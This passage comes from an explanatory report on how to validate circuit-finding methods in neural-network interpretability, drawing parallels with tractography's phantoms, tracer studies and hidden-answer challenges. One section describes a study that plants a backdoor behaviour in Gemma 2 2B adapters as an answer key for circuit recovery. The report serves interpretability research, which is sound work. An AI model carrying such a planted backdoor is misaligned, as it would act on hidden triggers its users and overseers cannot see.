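| 2, 0 | True | False | True |

Testing new inputs therefore shows that both circuits are incomplete, without anyone having to decide which is "real". But choosing the inputs is difficult. If an unusual prompt triggers a hidden mechanism and nobody tests such a prompt, a circuit that omits the mechanism will look complete.

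On a third view, several descriptions are acceptable if they work at different levels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that circuits are only one way to describe a mechanism. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described some recurrent networks as machines that move between a limited number of states. Makou and colleagues borrow from biology the idea that no level of description is privileged.

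On this view, each level has its own ground truth, and a description must correctly predict what happens when researchers change something at that level. So "the network computes XOR" and "four neurons contribute to the output" are both true, because they describe different levels. A circuit can still be wrong at its own level. If one person says that h₁ and h₂ are the whole mechanism and another says that h₃ and h₄ are, they disagree at the same level, and both are wrong about this network because all four neurons contribute.

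### Can a planted circuit settle the question?

On the strict view, a planted circuit can settle which circuit is the true one, but only if researchers check that training hasn't added another route. Suppose someone plants h₁ and h₂ in the XOR network, and training then adds h₃ and h₄. A search that finds h₃ and h₄ would have a precision and recall of zero against the planted circuit, because that answer key wrongly omits a route the network uses.

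Makou and colleagues checked for a similar problem when they trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules almost perfectly. They then removed groups of components from these models to check whether copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers depended on MLPs. One of the seven failed this check, even though its answers were almost all correct.

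In the six models that passed, ACDC clearly separated the two rules. Pairs of circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for pairs for different rules, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect when mechanisms differ. But the researchers knew only which groups of components each rule needed, so they couldn't check whether every edge was correct.

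SIIT, the stricter training behind InterpBench, penalises extra routes and would catch h₃ and h₄ in the XOR network. It could still miss a backup that is inactive under ordinary activations and takes over only when a planted component is set to zero. Yavuz notes that earlier researchers found attention heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when the main ones are removed. A researcher who uses a planted circuit as an answer key should therefore also remove the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears.

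A planted circuit is less necessary for someone who cares only about predictions, because they can test those against the model's outputs. Someone who accepts true circuits at several levels would treat the planted circuit as the right answer only at the level where the researchers planted it. For example, if the researchers assigned a step to a whole attention head, the planted circuit can't show which features inside the head carry out that step.

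## Which of tractography's validation strategies carry over to neural networks?

Phantoms and challenges with hidden answers carry over to neural networks with few changes, but tracer injections do so only in part. Knowing the start and end points can make tractography far more accurate but does very little for circuit tracing. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how the two fields validate their maps, so the verdicts below are based on comparing separate evidence from each field.

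| Tractography's strategy | Network counterpart | Does the reasoning carry over? | Easier in networks | Harder in networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracer injections | Interventions on the original model | Partly | Unlimited repeats on one individual | An effect is not a connection |
| Physical phantoms | Networks compiled from a program | Yes, for exposing failures | The design is exact and cheap to copy | Compiled networks look unlike trained ones |
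| Simulated brains | Circuits trained into a network | Yes, for exposing failures | Complexity is easy to adjust | Training can add other routes |
| Challenges with hidden answers | Contests on unpublished planted circuits | Yes | New answer keys cost little | Natural models have no answer key to hide |
| Known start and end points | Known inputs, outputs and intermediate steps | Weakly | Inputs and outputs are always known | They rule out almost nothing |
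| Several references together | Planted circuits, interventions, random networks, new prompts | Yes, if their errors differ | One team can run them all | Many of the checks rely on patching |

### Repeating an experiment on the same individual

Intervening on a neural network avoids several of the errors in tracer data. A researcher can change one activation, record the effect and start again from an identical copy of the network, while an anatomist can inject an animal at only a few sites and has one brain to slice afterwards. Repeated injections into one area of the cortex can give connection strengths that differ tenfold, but repeating an intervention on the same prompt gives essentially the same result. The researcher also avoids the errors that come from aligning brain slices.

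Intervening on the original model also avoids having to generalize from one species to another. *Animal models are useful in studying human neuroanatomy with tractography* (Roebroeck, Haber and colleagues, 2025) defends the use of animals but counts anatomical and biological differences between species among the limitations. Network researchers face a similar gap when they test a method on a small planted network and then apply it to a language model.

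However, a million interventions on copies of GPT-2 Small are still evidence about only one network. Networks with the same architecture can need different numbers of attention heads for the same task, so researchers have to train new networks from different random starting weights to learn whether a mechanism is typical.

Even with unlimited copies of a network, researchers can't test every combination of its components. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, notes that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLPs, which form 2¹⁵⁶ (about 9 × 10⁴⁶) possible subsets. Researchers can remove each component separately, and perhaps each pair, but must choose which larger groups to test.

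The greater difficulty is that a tracer shows where axons go, while an intervention shows how a system behaves after it has been disturbed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The immediate disruption therefore doesn't prove that the bird needs the region to sing. A network with fixed weights can't relearn a skill this way, but its later layers can partly compensate for an intervention within a single run, by an amount that varies between inputs.

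Comparing several interventions can reveal this kind of backup. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a movement for a short time before making it. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, activity there soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each side could apparently restore the other. The equivalent test in a neural network is to remove two components separately and then together. This is much easier than in mice because all three results can come from the same model and prompt.

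Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state the assumptions behind such tests. A claim based on activation patching assumes, among other things, that the circuit includes every relevant route and that the patch hasn't switched on a dormant one. A good faithfulness score doesn't test either assumption. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on assumptions, although six partly discussed them. They chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the count doesn't show how common the omission is. Tracer researchers have a similar problem with axons that pass through an injection site, but they know about this error and can allow for it.

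### A microprocessor as a phantom

Some neuroscientists have tested their tools on an artificial system with a known design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the steps of a program. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of its 3,510 switching transistors as it started up three video games, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the results.

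"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still produced its first image. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, and none is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

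Another test is closer to tractography because its aim was to recover connections. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in each of five parts of the chip and checked whether past activity in one part helped to predict activity in another. This method, called Granger causality, correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In one game it missed the influence in the opposite direction, and in another it reported communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording could recognise both errors because they knew the chip's design.

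Interpretability researchers have used the study as a warning about their own field, since they also remove components and build explanations from the effects. The comparison is fair, but the chip experiment was a harder test of the method than a typical circuit search. Starting up a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they would have learned more by removing transistors while the chip repeated a single operation. Circuit researchers try to isolate one operation by comparing prompts that differ in a single name or number.

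A sensible response to the warning is to build neural networks with known mechanisms and test whether the methods find them. Jonas and Kording recommend the same approach for neuroscience. But a network trained in the ordinary way may not learn the mechanism its builders intended. Forcing it to learn a particular mechanism may make it unlike ordinary networks, which is why Gupta and colleagues warn against tuning methods on compiled transformers.

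Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks are better than a microprocessor for testing neuroscience's tools, because they have more in common with the brain and researchers can still observe and change every part. Lindsay also prefers trained networks whose mechanisms nobody knows in advance. People who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and people who design the test case tend to choose mechanisms they already find easy to understand.

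In Lindsay's procedure, a tool succeeds fully only if its results suggest a new experiment that then confirms them. Lesser outcomes are a clear but untested prediction, a vague intuition, or nothing usable. Researchers would choose the tools and networks in advance and report every result, including failures.

Planted circuits and Lindsay's procedure make up for each other's weaknesses. Researchers can count missed and false edges only when they know the true circuit, as they do when they planted it, but a natural network can contain a mechanism that nobody would have thought to plant. Hiding the answer key from the people who run the method also deals with Lindsay's worry about steering, though not with the worry about a narrow choice of mechanisms.

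### When the planted answer is not the only one

A network may learn other routes besides the planted circuit. Masiak and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B by confining a backdoor behaviour to a designated set of latents in each adapter. They varied the size of that set and measured how much of each recovered circuit lay inside it.

| Latents designated in each adapter | Median share of the recovered circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance |
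|---|---|---|
| 8 of 64 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 of 64 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 of 64 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 of 64 | 42% | 1.6% |

In models trained without this confinement, only 11% of the recovered circuit fell inside the set of eight, about what would be expected by chance. The search results therefore depended on where the researchers had planted the behaviour. But when the planted set was small, more than half of the typical circuit lay outside it, even though each circuit had passed tests showing that it produced the behaviour and that removing it stopped the behaviour.

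These outside latents may be parts of working circuits rather than errors. Removing the planted set always stopped the backdoor, but the planted set alone produced it in only two of eleven models. In all eleven, a smaller circuit taken entirely from the planted set did produce it, so some planted latents must suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is missing. Masiak and colleagues conclude that several equivalent circuits exist, some of which mix planted latents with others. Scoring these mixed circuits strictly against the planted set would give them low precision even though they work.

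The 2015 simulated-brain challenge included an experiment well worth copying, in which trackers given the true fibre directions still produced false bundles. Circuit researchers could give a tracing method the true units of a planted circuit, instead of features from a transcoder, and have it find only the edges. If most of the false edges disappeared, the transcoder would be the main problem, but if they remained, better transcoders wouldn't be enough.

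### Keeping the answers hidden

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing circuit research has to an open tractography challenge, a contest that extended the MIB benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and they improved on earlier results by combining methods and by adding constraints to the search. The 2015 tractography challenge had 20 groups, so circuit researchers have much less evidence about how results vary between teams.

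For natural models, MIB scores methods on behavioural faithfulness, so a higher score doesn't show that a method has found more true edges. This matters when a team combines methods, because a combination of patching methods could keep an error they share, as a majority vote among tracking methods would have done in the macaque.

Contests with hidden planted circuits would be a stronger test, and organisers could make new test networks far more cheaply than IronTract's organisers could prepare another injected monkey. A contest could use dozens of networks and replace them each year so that nobody could tune their methods on old answers.

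The organisers of a contest can hide only the list of planted edges. Contestants need the network's weights to trace a circuit, and with the weights they can calculate its behavioural faithfulness and keep adjusting their method until the score improves. The organisers should also plant circuits in more than one way. If every network came from the same training procedure, a method could end up detecting signs of that procedure, such as the unusually small gradients in InterpBench models, instead of the circuit.

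### Why known end points help so little

Circuit researchers always know where a circuit starts and ends, because these points are the prompt and the output. But knowing them rules out almost no edges, because every component in a transformer can read from the input and write to the output. Each of the 32,000 or so edges in GPT-2 Small therefore lies on some path from the prompt to the output.

General rules about anatomy don't have a useful counterpart in neural networks either. The rule that streamlines may cross between the hemispheres only through known bridges is useful because tracking software often breaks it. The corresponding rules for a transformer are that information can't move from a later layer to an earlier one, or from a later word to an earlier one. A circuit-finding method already follows these rules because the network's design allows no other path.

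Knowledge of the intermediate steps would help more. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched the microprocessor for adders if they had known it contained them. Similarly, a researcher who knows a model identifies Texas before it names Austin can search for components that represent Texas. But in a natural model, researchers usually still need to test whether that step exists. If they keep only paths that pass through "Texas", the finished circuit will contain the step whether or not the model depends on it. As with tracking rules drawn from tracer data, they can address this by writing the rule using one set of prompts or models and testing it, unchanged, on another.

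### Comparing a circuit with chance

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper, makes the most explicit case for borrowing methods from neuroscience. It deals with network neuroscience, which treats the brain as a graph and studies properties such as hubs and clusters. The paper argues that a transformer can be turned into many different graphs, so researchers should declare five things before they make claims about one:

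- which components are the nodes
- how they turn positive, negative and directed effects into edges
- which prompts the graph covers
- which null model, or chance comparison, they will use
- which behaviour the graph should predict.

One of its eight proposed tests checks whether the most connected components in a transformer, the hubs, also connect to each other unusually often. Hubs have many edges, so some would link to each other even if connections were random. The test therefore compares the share of possible edges between hubs that exist with the average share after the edges are shuffled, keeping each component's number of connections the same. If these shares were 30% and 28% (invented numbers), the ratio would be 30/28 = 1.07, and the hubs' large number of edges would explain almost all of the connections between them. The proposed test fails if the ratio is 1 or less, or if the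 hubs overlap with independently identified important components no more than expected by chance.

*A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments, so it offers a plan without evidence that it works. It also doesn't discuss tractography or whether the edges in a graph are real. Shuffling can show that a pattern in a graph is unlikely to arise by chance, but a graph full of false edges can contain such patterns too. The paper's requirements are still useful for validation because they stop researchers from choosing the nodes, threshold or comparison after seeing the result.

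Neural networks also allow a chance comparison that is impossible with a brain. A researcher can replace all the learned weights with random ones and run the same analysis again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes doing this many times. (The title alludes to a demonstration in which careless statistics found "brain activity" in a dead fish.) If the method's score on the real network is T_obs, and B random networks give the scores T₁, …, T_B, then

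p = (1 + number of random networks with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 99 random networks score at least as well as the real one, p = 3/100 = 0.03. A low p-value shows that the explanation depends on something the network learned, but the explanation may still be incorrect. A circuit with half its edges wrong could still score much better than any circuit found in a random network.

### Using several references together

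Tracers, microscopy and phantoms have different limitations, so tractography researchers combine them. They haven't settled how much of this evidence is enough, and Descoteaux and colleagues call for agreement on what researchers need to show before treating a tract as real.

Circuit researchers need several references for the same reason. Makou and colleagues note that different combinations of search method and score find different parts of the manually identified "John and Mary" circuit, and that none finds all of it. Toolkits such as *CircuitKIT* make it easier to compare search methods, but methods that agree could all miss the same backup route.

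A good set of references would combine checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as planted circuits, interventions and predictions about new prompts. If a method passes all three, a shared error is less likely to explain the result. Three more patching scores would add much less information.

### A worked protocol

The following example shows how these strategies could fit together. All of its numbers are invented.

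Organisers train planted circuits into four small networks. They check that, in each network, removing the circuit stops the behaviour and removing random groups of other components does not. They replace any network that fails. They then define the edges, the prompts and the type of ablation in writing. A team receives one network with its answer key and three without.

The team tunes its method on the first network, fixes every setting, and runs the method once on each of the others. Before the test, everyone agrees that the method must reach a precision of at least 0.5 on every hidden network.

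| Network | Possible edges | Real edges | Reported edges | Correct edges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning network | 200 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hidden, similar circuit | 200 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hidden, two tasks sharing MLPs | 600 | 30 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Hidden, with a backup route | 1,500 | 50 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The fall from 0.90 to 0.80 suggests the team fitted its settings slightly too closely to one circuit. The later falls suggest the method has trouble with shared components and backup routes. The last two networks are also larger, so the organisers would need to test a large network with a simple circuit to separate the effects of size and complexity.

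The results should stay separate. The average precision on the hidden networks is 0.60, which would conceal the failure on the last one.

Next, the team traces a circuit in a natural model with 100,000 edges, and the method reports 100 of them. Before patching any edges, the team writes down how much each patch should change the task score, and in which direction. If 75 of the 100 predictions are correct within the agreed margin, compared with 40 for a simple rule that chooses the edges with the largest activations, the method has found something the simple rule misses. However, the 75% isn't comparable with the precision scores in the table, because an edge can affect the output without being part of the mechanism the team has described.

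The team also has to look for edges that the method missed. It patches 1,000 random edges from outside the circuit and finds that two of them have a clear effect. That is only 0.2%, but 0.2% of the 99,900 outside edges is about 200. The estimated recall, counting only edges that matter by themselves, is therefore

75/(75 + 200) = 0.27

Two hits are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed edges runs from about 24 to 720, so recall could be anywhere from 9% to 76%. The team needs a much larger sample before it can say whether the circuit is nearly complete.

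The team also makes predictions about pairs of edges to check for backup routes. If the circuit contains two alternative routes, the team might predict that blocking either one alone will lower the gap between the right and wrong answers by less than 0.2, and that blocking both will lower it by at least 3. Finally, the team uses the circuit to predict which unusual prompts will make the unaltered model fail, then tests the model on those prompts.

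Even if most of these predictions succeed, the method has still missed its target on the network with a backup route, so the team can't claim that it reliably recovers such circuits. The team can report that the method did well on simpler planted circuits, and that this particular circuit makes useful predictions about the natural model but may leave out many important edges.
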